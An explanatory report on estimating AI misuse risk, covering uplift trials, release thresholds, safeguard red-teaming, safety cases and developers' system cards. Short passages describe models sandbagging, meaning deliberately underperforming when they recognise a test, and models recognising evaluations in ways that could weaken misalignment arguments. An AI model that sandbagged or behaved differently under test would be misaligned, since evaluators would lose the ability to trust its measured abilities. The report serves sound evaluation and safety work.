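if the attempts are independent. An attacker who can recognise the correct answer gets most of the benefit of those ten attempts. A novice who can't tell which answer is correct gets much less, so the developer needs to decide which of the two it is modelling.

Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. Ziosi and colleagues say the methods for anticipating misuse are immature, partly because a frontier model's abilities vary with the prompt, the connected tools and the setting.

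Testing too early has the same effect. A trial with human volunteers takes weeks, so the developer may start it with a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. If M improves after that, the trial has measured a weaker model than the one customers will use. To check for this, the developer can run the same quick tests on the checkpoint and the finished model. If the finished model did clearly better, the trial result would be out of date, though the developer still wouldn't know how much the uplift had grown.

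A model may also recognise that it is being tested and perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Touzet and colleagues warn that risk models will become less reliable if AI models do this routinely. One check is to train M briefly on similar tasks. If its score jumps by more than such brief training could explain, that suggests M already had the ability. The absence of a jump is only weak evidence that M lacks the ability, because the training may have failed to bring it out.

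### Comparing people with and without the model

In the harder of M's two trials, 100 people were randomly assigned to use M and 100 to use web search alone. The task was completed by 20 people in the M group and 5 in the web search group, so the uplift was 15 percentage points.

Another 200 people would have given a somewhat different figure. The usual way to show this is a 95% interval, a range calculated so that, over many repeated trials, about 95 in 100 such ranges would contain the true uplift. For M, the calculation is:

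standard error = √(0.20 × 0.80 / 100 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 100) ≈ 0.046

95% interval = 0.15 ± 1.96 × 0.046, or about 6 to 24 points

The whole range is above zero, so the developer can be fairly confident that M helps. It can be less confident that M is over the 10-point threshold, because the range includes values on both sides. The range accounts only for chance differences between groups of volunteers, not for errors from eliciting M badly or picking a task unlike the dangerous work.

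Suppose instead that only 11 people had succeeded with M. The uplift would be 6 points, with an interval from about −1.5 to 13.5. Because the interval includes zero, a scientific paper would report "no significant difference" between the groups. That result wouldn't show that M is harmless, since the interval also includes 13 points, which is well over the threshold. To argue that M is safe, the developer would have to show that the trial excludes any uplift large enough to worry about.

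*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of its kind, which ran into this problem. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks, between June and August 2025, to attempt five laboratory tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to have internet access and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, and firewalls blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

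Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main measure, the share of people who completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI either greatly reducing novices' success rate or more than doubling it.

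The range is so wide because so few people succeeded. The researchers planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised success from 6.6% to about 12%.

Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped somewhat. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. That gap narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session (79.7% against 62.5%). The researchers also broke the work into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. Using a statistical model that combined all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success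 at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis, so it deserves less weight than the main result. But it uses the partial progress that the main measure ignores, and it makes a very large effect from the AI models of mid-2025 unlikely. M's invented fourfold rise, from 5% to 20%, would be well outside the range.

The trial looks more reassuring when its result is given in percentage points, the unit M's developer uses. The difference is −1.4 points, and the formula used for M gives a rough interval of −9 to 6, which excludes a 10-point uplift. But when few people succeed at a task, a threshold in points can allow a large proportional increase. A rise from 6.6% to 12% would be less than 10 points, and it would nearly double the number of people who could do the work.

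The participants may also have got less out of the models than a determined attacker would. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Still, the people who used AI most were no better at growing cells, so heavier use alone would probably not have changed the result. The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because the organisers provided the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project.

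Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, and that warning has become more important as models have improved. Most of the trial used models available in June 2025, such as Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5. Participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks, after OpenAI released it on 7 August. By the time the paper appeared in February 2026, developers already had stronger models. Anthropic, which supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence, found that the results remained ambiguous, partly for this reason. A developer releasing a model now could reuse the trial's design and its data on how people do without AI, but would need new data on how much its own model helps.

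### Turning uplift into a probability

To turn the 15 points into a risk, M's developer needs two more numbers. Suppose that its experts settle on 200 attempts a year and a 1% chance of harm for each completed task:

200 × 0.15 × 0.01 = 0.30 added harmful events a year

That is about one extra event every three years. If events happen independently at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − e^(−0.30), or about 26%. A harmful event here means any incident in which someone is hurt, and most would be much smaller than the serious attacks in the earlier example, where M raised the yearly chance from 1.0% to 1.3%.

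The trial supplies only one of the three inputs. The table shows how the answer changes when each input varies over a plausible range and the others stay fixed.

| Input | Best estimate | Range | Added events a year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 200 | 50 to 500 | 0.08 to 0.75 | Expert judgement |
| Added chance of success | 15 points | 6 to 24 points | 0.12 to 0.48 | Trial |
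| Chance that a completed task leads to harm | 1% | 0.2% to 3% | 0.06 to 0.90 | Expert judgement |

The trial result took the most work to obtain but contributes the least uncertainty of the three inputs. It is still partly a judgement, because the developer has to assume that success at the harmless task predicts success at the dangerous one. Doubling the number of volunteers would narrow only the range in the middle row.

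The sum also leaves things out. It assumes that M has no effect on how many people try. If M's availability raised the number of attempts from 200 to 300, the added risk would be

300 × 0.20 × 0.01 − 200 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.50 events a year

Murray and colleagues avoid this mistake by estimating four things separately: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage of an attack, and the damage from each success. An AI model could change any of them. M's sum leaves out damage, so an event that injures one person counts the same as one that injures hundreds.

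Multiplying averages can also mislead. Suppose that all the extra successes come from the most determined half of the attackers, whose successes lead to harm 1.8% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the other half. The average is still 1%, but the 30 extra successes would lead to 30 × 0.018 = 0.54 harmful events a year instead of 0.30. Touzet and colleagues criticise existing work for overlooking such dependencies. They recommend Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that show how the probability of one event depends on another.

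When there is no data for an input, developers can ask experts in a structured way. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates and reasons anonymously, a facilitator summarises the answers, and the experts revise their estimates over several rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or forceful member to sway the others. Touzet and colleagues also recommend training experts to judge how sure they are and choosing people from different backgrounds. Experts still have biases, and may, for example, overestimate the chance of another attack after a widely reported one because it comes easily to mind.

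Murray and colleagues ask each expert for a most likely value and a range around it. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws a value for every input, combines the draws, and repeats this thousands of times. The output is a spread of possible results, which shows uncertainty that the single figure of 0.30 does not. But the simulation can't improve on the estimates that go into it, and those may come from very few people. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to cyberattacks, but its Delphi study involved nine cybersecurity experts and covered only one scenario. A single expert reviewed each model of the risk without AI. The researchers also tried using language models to produce estimates in bulk, with one expert checking the results for implausible values.

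Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on how large the risk without AI can be. M's inputs imply a baseline of 200 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.10 harmful events a year, or one every ten years. At that rate, the chance of ten years without any is about 37%, so such a decade would be unsurprising. Had the experts put the chance of harm at 10% instead of 1%, the baseline would be one event a year, and the chance of ten years without any would be about 1 in 22,000. If none had occurred in that time, the developer would know that at least one of its inputs was far too high. This check works less well for the added risk, because no model like M existed in past years.

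Some safety engineers would reject a figure like 0.30. Touzet and colleagues describe the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which certifies that submarines can stay watertight and recover from flooding. The programme requires evidence from measurements and tests rather than probability estimates, because nobody can verify the estimates. Nuclear regulators require both calculated probabilities and proof that a plant would survive certain severe accidents, however unlikely. Touzet and colleagues want AI developers to provide both kinds of evidence, but they accept that today's models are too poorly understood for the second kind.

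Numbers this uncertain are still useful, provided nobody mistakes them for measurements. If one expert thinks 1% of completed tasks would lead to harm and another thinks 0.1%, they can argue about the reasons for that tenfold difference. Two experts who both call the risk "low" might never discover that they disagree. But M's developer should not let the release depend on whether the estimate is 0.30 or 0.25, because a small change in any one input could move it that far.

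### When tests cannot rule out a danger

Most company policies avoid this calculation by relying on capability thresholds. A developer with such a policy still has to decide what to do when the evidence is unclear. For M, the threshold is 10 points and the uplift could be anywhere from 6 to 24.

It could treat M as over the threshold only if the whole range were above 10 points. M would then count as under the threshold, despite a best estimate of 15. Alternatively, it could treat M as over the threshold unless the whole range were below 10. Under this "cannot rule out" rule, both M and the version of M with 11 successes and an uplift of 6 points would get the stronger safeguards.

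The choice affects how carefully a developer tests. Suppose M's developer had recruited only 20 people for each group and found the same success rates, with 4 successes against 1. The interval would run from about −5 to 35 points. If a model counted as dangerous only once the developer had proved it was, this poor trial would help the developer avoid the safeguards. Under the "cannot rule out" rule, the developer would need a better trial to avoid them.

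Anthropic applied the rule to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The threshold concerned models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the substitute tests, and that some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic couldn't rule out the need for stronger safeguards, so it switched them on while it continued testing. It did rule out the need for the next level up. It said it might remove the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold.

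Hong and colleagues' trial included Opus 4 and might have helped to settle the question. But its results came out nine months after the release and did not separate Opus 4's effect from that of the other models, and the main result was compatible with anything from harm to substantial help. A developer that waited for proof before adding safeguards would have gone those nine months without them and still not had an answer.

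OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. The company's threshold for "High" capability in biology was the ability to meaningfully help a novice trying to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this but treated it as High. It used almost the same wording when it classified the reasoning version of GPT-5. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, said that releasing ChatGPT agent without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Fortune, 2025).

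The doubt about GPT-6 Astra lasted less than four weeks. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without human help. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of tests and expert opinions. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet new security requirements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stressed that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model.

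On 1 September, OpenAI decided that Astra met the threshold. It was the first model to do so, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra had scored 100% on a test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI worried that it might have seen the answers in training, which would overstate its ability. The company built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra again did much better than the previous model. Experts then tried it on a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and worked out how to use them. OpenAI released Astra two days after the decision, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

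OpenAI could settle the question quickly because it could test Astra on real software, which made the test very close to the hazard. Biology has no equivalent test, so a developer has to wait for experiments with living cells and human volunteers, then use the results from a harmless task to judge a dangerous one. The "cannot rule out" rule therefore matters most in biology, where a developer may still be unsure about a model after the company has a better one.

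The rule has drawbacks. Filters block some legitimate work, and OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could interrupt tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic found the burden of its stronger safeguards manageable in 2025 but says it may not be at higher levels of capability. The rule also does little to convince outsiders. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act, but found that "we can't be sure" was a weak argument.

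A company also has to decide how much evidence is enough to rule a danger out, and it can lower that standard when the safeguards would be expensive. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage people's work, rather than treating the model as over the threshold. The report gave outsiders some reasoning to examine, but a strict "cannot rule out" rule would have triggered the full requirements, given the same doubts.

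For M, the rule determines only whether the developer needs stronger safeguards. To work out whether those safeguards are good enough, the developer also needs the uplift of 15 points and the range from 6 to 24. If it keeps only the result "over the threshold", nobody can calculate how much danger will remain.

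## Estimating what safeguards leave and deciding on release

M's developer estimated that M without safeguards would add 0.30 harmful events a year. To estimate the residual risk, it also needs to know how often the safeguards fail. It hires testers, gives them harmful tasks to attempt with the safeguards on, and counts how often they get useful help from M. They get it in 20 of 400 attempts, or 5%, with a 95% interval of 3.3% to 7.6%.

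residual risk = unmitigated risk × share of harmful attempts that get through

0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015 added harmful events a year

That is about one extra event every 67 years. If the developer had used the competitor's model as its baseline, M's uplift would have been 2 points instead of 15. Its unmitigated risk would have been 200 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.04, and its residual risk 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.002, or one extra event every 500 years, even though the model, safeguards and test results would have been the same.

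### What a safeguard test measures

The multiplication works only if one test attempt corresponds to everything an attacker would do to get help. Suppose each of the 400 attempts had been a single conversation. An attacker whom M refuses can start another one, and if every conversation had an independent 5% chance of working, 14 of them would give him a chance of

1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%

The residual risk would then be about 0.15, ten times the developer's figure. Real attempts aren't independent, because someone who doesn't know how to get past a filter may fail every time, and someone who finds a way can reuse it. For M, an attempt therefore means a tester's full day of work on one task, with as many conversations as the account-ban rules allow.

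The distribution of successes among testers also matters. If ten testers made 40 attempts each, all 20 successes could belong to one tester who succeeded half the time. The interval of 3% to 8% is calculated as if the 400 attempts were independent, but the developer would have learned about only ten people, one of whom is very good at getting past the safeguards. The residual risk would depend on how many attackers are as good as she is, and on whether such a person would share the method.

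Most developers use several safeguards together, and multiplying the failure rates from separate tests can understate how often all of them fail. Suppose M's refusal training fails in 80 of the 400 attempts (20%) and its output filter misses 100 (25%). If the failures were unrelated, both would fail in 0.20 × 0.25 = 5% of attempts. But the developer may have trained both on the same examples of harmful requests, so a request unlike those examples could get past both. In the worst case, the filter misses all 80 attempts that got past the refusals, so 20% get through and the residual risk is 0.06. The developer can't tell from separate tests which figure is right, so it has to test the safeguards together, as it did to get M's 20 in 400, or test the filter on attempts that have already got past the refusals.

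Testers can be better or worse than real attackers. A hired specialist usually knows far more about evading safeguards than a novice, but works for only a few weeks. Customers can keep trying for as long as the model is on sale. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from seven companies. This shows how much a large crowd can find, though it doesn't give a failure rate without the number of failed attacks. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that this kind of testing depends heavily on the testers' skill and regularly misses problems before release.

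Testers may also not try very hard. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, point out that an employee who owns shares in the company may not want to delay a release, and that anyone can get bored. The developer in their example hires outside contractors, pays them a bonus for getting past the safeguards, and drops those who do much worse than the rest. It gives them at least as much money and information as a novice attacker would have. Testers still can't break the law, so experts have to estimate how much illegal methods would help someone get a new account after a ban.

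### A worked safety case

Clymer and colleagues use these tests in a complete safety case for an imaginary AI assistant. Without safeguards, the assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm, so an argument from inability isn't available. The main claims are:

- Top claim: with its safeguards, the assistant doesn't raise the risk from one class of harms above a set threshold.
  - Sub-claim: the assistant could raise that risk only by helping novices along one particular path to harm.
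  - Sub-claim: while the safeguards and the developer's procedures are in place, the risk from that path stays below the threshold. Tests give a cautious estimate of the risk one month ahead, and the developer corrects any dangerous trend within a month.
  - Sub-claim: the safeguards will stay in place for as long as the assistant is available.

M's developer counted how many attempts got past the safeguards, but Clymer and colleagues measure how long it takes to get past them. Each tester produces a curve showing how many harmful requests he has fulfilled after a given number of hours. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give, so partial successes count. In the main test, when a tester does something that would have led to a ban, the developer tells him so and adds time to his total instead of banning him. A separate team works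 out how much time to add.

To turn those hours into a risk, the developer estimates how long attackers are willing to keep going. The yearly risk in any situation is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the expected damage from a success, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t, and f(t) describes how the time people will spend varies from one attacker to another. The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant and for a world with the protected assistant, then subtracts one from the other. For the protected assistant, it takes the success curve of the unprotected one and shifts it to later times:

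p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests, Q is how many a novice makes per day with an unprotected model, and E(r) is the extra time the novice needs to get r requests past the safeguards.

Suppose a novice would need ten weeks to get all the help he wants from the unprotected model, and evading the safeguards would add another twenty. Suppose also that 80 of 200 attackers would persist for ten weeks, but only 8 for thirty. The safeguards then cut the number who get full help by 90%, even though anyone patient enough can get past them. A developer that measured only whether testers eventually succeeded would conclude that the safeguards were useless.

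Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind this model. They admit that some are false but think a developer can make all of them cautious. They assume that the assistant's release doesn't change the number of attempts each year, an assumption also used in M's simple sum, and that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attacker needs. They also assume that attempts are independent, that novices make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, that making more than a fixed number of requests a day wouldn't help them, and that nobody succeeds in under two weeks.

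The independence assumption is weakest when someone publishes a way round all the safeguards, because many attackers then benefit at once. When Clymer and colleagues simulate this case, the risk takes three months to rise above the threshold because attacks take a long time to carry out, so a developer that responds within one month is in time. They chose the one month arbitrarily, and the three months follow from example inputs. They also keep the number of attempts unchanged, although a widely publicised failure might well attract more people. Clymer and colleagues say their approach is hard to justify for harms that need only a few requests, and they leave harms that happen quickly as an open question.

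The paper shows how to get from a safeguard test to a release decision, and how to update the answer after release. But several of its claims rest mainly on expert assessment, including that there is only one serious path to harm and that the test requests resemble those of real attackers. If either of these two is wrong, more hours of testing won't correct the error.

### How much risk to accept

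To decide whether to release a model, a developer needs an acceptance criterion as well as an estimate of residual risk. Ziosi and colleagues give two examples from older industries. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. When a risk falls between two such limits, safety engineers commonly require the operator to reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable.

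AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, for good reasons. A developer can test what its model can do, but a risk estimate also depends on expert judgement. A developer that wanted to release its model could choose the experts' lower figures, and no one could prove it wrong. A capability threshold also gives a company time to prepare stronger safeguards before it needs them.

But a capability threshold doesn't specify how good those safeguards must be. Ziosi and colleagues argue that it captures the possibility of harm but often neglects circumstances such as who the attackers are, which makes safeguards harder to justify and adjust. Two models with the same capabilities may pose very different risks if only a hundred vetted laboratories can use one and anyone can use the other. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the aim of showing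 that the risk of misuse is "tolerably low", but this can't serve as an acceptance criterion until someone specifies how low that is.

A threshold can also hide a tolerance for risk that nobody chose. M's developer requires stronger safeguards at 10 points of uplift. With the same inputs as before, a model just under that threshold would add almost

200 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.20 harmful events a year

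with no special safeguards at all. If the developer thinks that is too much, its threshold is too high. Ziosi and colleagues describe proposals to derive capability thresholds from explicit levels of risk, which would reveal such conflicts. That seems the best use of both: the risk level shows where the threshold should be and how well the safeguards must work, and the threshold tells the developer when to act.

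M's developer sets two limits before it has any results. The first is 5 points of uplift after safeguards, which M easily meets with 15 × 0.05 = 0.75 points. The second is 0.05 added harmful events a year, or one every twenty years. This is stricter, since 5 points of uplift would mean 0.10 events a year. The limit of 0.05 events is the developer's judgment of how much harm it may impose on other people, which no test could determine.

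The developer applies the limit twice:

| Inputs | Unmitigated risk | Share that gets through | Residual risk | Below 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimates | 0.30 | 5% | 0.015 | Yes |
| Upper ends of both intervals | 0.48 | 7.6% | about 0.036 | Yes |

The 0.48 comes from an uplift of 24 points, the upper end of the trial's interval. Combining it with the upper end for the safeguards gives 0.036, which is cautious because both errors would have to be large and in the same direction for the true figure to be that high. But 0.036 is not a 95% bound. To get one, the developer would have to work out how the two errors combine, for example by simulation.

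The second row is also cautious only about the two inputs the developer measured. It still uses 200 attempts a year and a 1% chance of harm. If the experts' upper figures of 500 attempts and 3% were right, even the best estimates from the tests would give 500 × 0.15 × 0.03 × 0.05 ≈ 0.11, more than twice the limit. M passes, but the people deciding on release should know that this result depends partly on expert opinion. The European Union's code of practice calls for a safety margin that covers errors in the assessment, later changes in the model and failures of safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often omit such a margin.

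The limit also does not cover everything M might do. If M had four other dangers, each adding 0.04 events a year, each would pass on its own, but together they would add 0.16 events a year. According to Ziosi and colleagues, company policies mostly judge dangers one at a time and do not address the combined risk. Harms as different as deaths and stolen data are hard to add up, but a developer can at least list them side by side for the people deciding on release.

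If M had failed, the developer could have improved the safeguards and tested again, offered M only to vetted customers, or held it back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Making a filter stricter may be the quickest remedy, but it usually blocks more legitimate work too.

### How far to trust the argument

M's figure of 0.015 is only as reliable as the argument behind it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a weather forecast. If a forecaster's predictions of sunshine have come true 19 times in 20, he can say he is 95% confident in his forecast of sunshine for tomorrow, where the 95% describes the reliability of his forecasting rather than the weather.

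Even a small doubt can change M's result. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the safeguard test is misleading and that the safeguards in fact stop nothing. The expected residual risk is then

0.95 × 0.015 + 0.05 × 0.30 ≈ 0.029

which is nearly double the original figure. With a 20% chance that the test is misleading, it would be 0.072, and M would fail. M stays within the limit only if the developer can be at least 88% sure of its safeguard test.

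Reviewers look for such doubts, which are called defeaters. A reviewer of M's case might notice that the developer updated the filter after the test, so customers will face a version that nobody tested. The developer could answer this by repeating some of the attempts with the new filter. Barrett and colleagues use a method called Assurance 2.0, developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Under this method, a claim counts as unsupported until someone has dealt with every defeater against it, and so does every claim that depends on it. The developer must assess and explicitly accept the risk from any minor doubt that remains.

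Barrett and colleagues expect developers to miss some of the defeaters in their own cases, because they want to show that the system is safe. They recommend appointing people inside and outside the company whose job is to find faults. As an example, they mention a missile defence system in which outside reviewers found a risk of accidental launch.

Putting a number on confidence is much harder. One way is to estimate the probability that each part of the argument is right and multiply these probabilities. If M's three sub-claims were independent and each 90% likely to be true, the top claim would be 0.9³ ≈ 73% likely. A more cautious way is to add up the probabilities that each sub-claim is false, which makes the top claim at least 1 − 0.3 = 70% likely even if the sub-claims aren't independent.

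Barrett and colleagues tried both methods on a small piece of a published safety case about cyberattacks, the claim that a developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. This piece has seven components, and a full safety case has many more. To be 95% confident in the claim, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). With lower example values, including 60%, 80% and 90% for the three main sub-claims, multiplying the confidence values gave 20%, and adding up the doubts gave no assurance.

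These results arise partly because every component of the argument has to be true. A developer can do better by supporting one claim with several arguments. If two independent arguments are each 80% likely to be sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 96%. But if both rely on the same test, a flaw in that test defeats both, so the second argument adds much less than it seems to.

To estimate the component probabilities, Barrett and colleagues experimented with a Delphi panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model. The panel estimated how likely each of eight defeaters to the cyber case was to hold. Seven of the estimates were between 62% and 73%, including 66% for the defeater that evaluators might bias the test tasks under pressure. Repeated runs gave similar answers, which Barrett and colleagues count in the method's favour, but copies of one model can all give similar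 wrong answers. The researchers expect that further work on the safety case would remove or reduce most of the defeaters.

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that reliable absolute figures for confidence may often be impossible to produce. Barrett and colleagues still think that trying to produce them improves a safety case, because it shows which doubts matter most. For M, it shows that the release depends on being 88% sure of one test. The developer can then focus its remaining effort on that test, without having to claim that the whole case is, say, 93% certain.

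### How Anthropic worded its judgement on Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. In the executive summary of the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 abilities, which relate to making known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2 abilities, which relate to new ones. It reasons that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and still had several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for that model. It says it is releasing Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

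The summary omits how often harmful requests get past those safeguards, how much biological risk remains, and how much Anthropic would accept. If M's developer likewise reported only that M is over the 10-point threshold and has the same filters as the last model, nobody could calculate the 0.015 or compare it with a limit.

The reasoning may still be sound. If a new model is hardly more capable than the last one and its safeguards work as well, the residual risk should be about the same. But that is reassuring only if the earlier risk was acceptable, and a long series of models can each be judged by comparison with the one before. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, concluded overall that the model did not go beyond the capabilities of the company's most capable model.

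The same safeguards may also need to block more harmful requests on a new model. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent, without the extra protections used in production, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. But it did better than its predecessor, Opus 5, in longer conversations about biological weapons. Neither result shows how much misuse would get past the full set of safeguards.

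On cybersecurity, Anthropic reports that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, meaning a way around the safeguards serious enough for its top rating. It has also temporarily chosen a wider safety margin while it works to make its filters block fewer harmless requests. The summary gives neither the size of the margin nor the amount of searching for jailbreaks, so readers can't judge from it how reassuring these statements are.

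For misalignment, Anthropic does state a level of risk, which it calls "low". In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explained that it was changing its assessment from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. One word therefore expresses both how large the company thinks the risk is and how sure it is of that estimate. If M's developer did the same, a reader who saw the rating change couldn't tell whether residual risk had risen from 0.015 to 0.029 or the developer had new doubts about the safeguard test.

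The system card refers readers to the August Risk Report for this judgement, and that document is much closer to a safety case. In it, Anthropic breaks the argument into numbered claims, including one that its threat modelling is sufficient, and lists the argument's limitations. It gives four separate arguments for the claim that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, each of which on its own supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them is reasonable if they fail for different reasons. But Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that could weaken several of the four arguments at once.

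Anthropic also cites outside testing that agreed with its view of Opus 5.5's ability to do AI research. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, had access to the model for ten business days and assessed whether it would dramatically speed up research at Anthropic. METR says it did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or to assess the model's alignment. Its findings therefore support Anthropic's claim about one capability, but they are not an outside judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable.

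## How a deadline changes the estimate

Suppose M's developer has announced a launch date and its tests are running late. With less time, the developer collects less evidence, so its estimate of residual risk becomes less certain. People who want to meet the date may also make choices that favour release, which lowers the estimate.

A reviewer can usually see missing evidence more easily than bias. If M's trial has few volunteers, the interval around its estimated uplift gets wider. If the developer picks a more flattering comparison, the interval may be no wider but centred on the wrong number. Recruiting more volunteers would narrow the interval without correcting the bias.

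### Cutting model M's tests short

Each attempt in M's safeguard test takes a tester a full day, so ten testers need 40 working days, or eight weeks, to make 400 attempts. To save time, the developer makes only 40 attempts, which take four days. It also cuts the uplift trial from 100 people in each group to 20. The success rates happen to stay the same. In the trial, 4 of 20 people succeed with M and 1 of 20 with web search, and in the safeguard test, 2 of the 40 attempts get past the safeguards.

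| | Full tests | Shortened tests |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift, with 95% interval | 15 points (6 to 24) | 15 points (−5 to 35) |
| Share that gets through, with 95% interval | 5% (3.3% to 7.6%) | 5% (0.6% to 17%) |
| Residual risk, best estimates | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Residual risk, upper ends of both intervals | about 0.036 | about 0.12 |
| Chance of detecting a 15-point uplift | about 91% | about 31% |

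The uplift interval comes from the same formula as before, and the interval for the safeguards from an exact method that suits small counts. Combining the two upper ends gives

200 × 0.35 × 0.01 × 0.17 ≈ 0.12 added harmful events a year

The developer has set a limit of 0.05. If it judges the case by the best estimates, M passes with either set of tests, so testing less does not count against M. If it judges by the upper ends, M passes with the full tests but fails with the shortened ones.

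Shortening either test alone would fail M when the upper ends are used. With the short trial and the full safeguard test, the figure is 0.70 × 0.076 ≈ 0.053. With the full trial and the short safeguard test, it is 0.48 × 0.17 ≈ 0.08. If the developer has time for only one full-size test, it should keep the safeguard test.

The last row of the table gives the chance that a trial of that size would produce an interval entirely above zero if M's true uplift were 15 points. The short trial's figures are rough because the formula works badly when only five people succeed across both groups. Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small counts, would detect the uplift only about 17% of the time.

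The uncertainty in short tests can also become bias if a developer reports only its best result. Suppose M's safeguards fail in 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. A test of 40 attempts then has a 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 13% chance of finding no failures, which would make the best estimate of residual risk zero. If the developer runs this test after each of three filter changes that have no effect, it has a 34% chance of getting at least one perfect result. If it reports only that result, chance will make the model look safer than it is.

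### Less testing, and faster tests

A smaller sample is the easiest cut to notice because the developer normally reports how many people and attempts it used. A reader may not know that the developer had planned for more, but the cut appears as a difference between the numbers in the plan and those in the report.

Weaker elicitation is harder to spot because it changes the quality of the evidence without changing the amount. Suppose the developer has a week instead of a month to prepare M for the trial, and so doesn't connect it to the laboratory planning tools that an attacker might use. Then 14 of 100 people succeed with M instead of 20. The uplift is 9 points, just below the developer's threshold of 10, and the interval is about 1 to 17 points, slightly narrower than before. This can happen without anyone wanting a low figure, simply because the developer stopped early.

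The best evidence of weak elicitation is a log of the hours spent, the tools connected and the scores along the way. If M scored 31% on a quick practice test in the first week, 38% in the second and 44% in the third, and the specialists stopped there, M was still improving and its full ability was probably higher. If the scores had been 42%, 44% and 44%, stopping would have been more reasonable. Without the intermediate scores, a reviewer can't tell these two situations apart.

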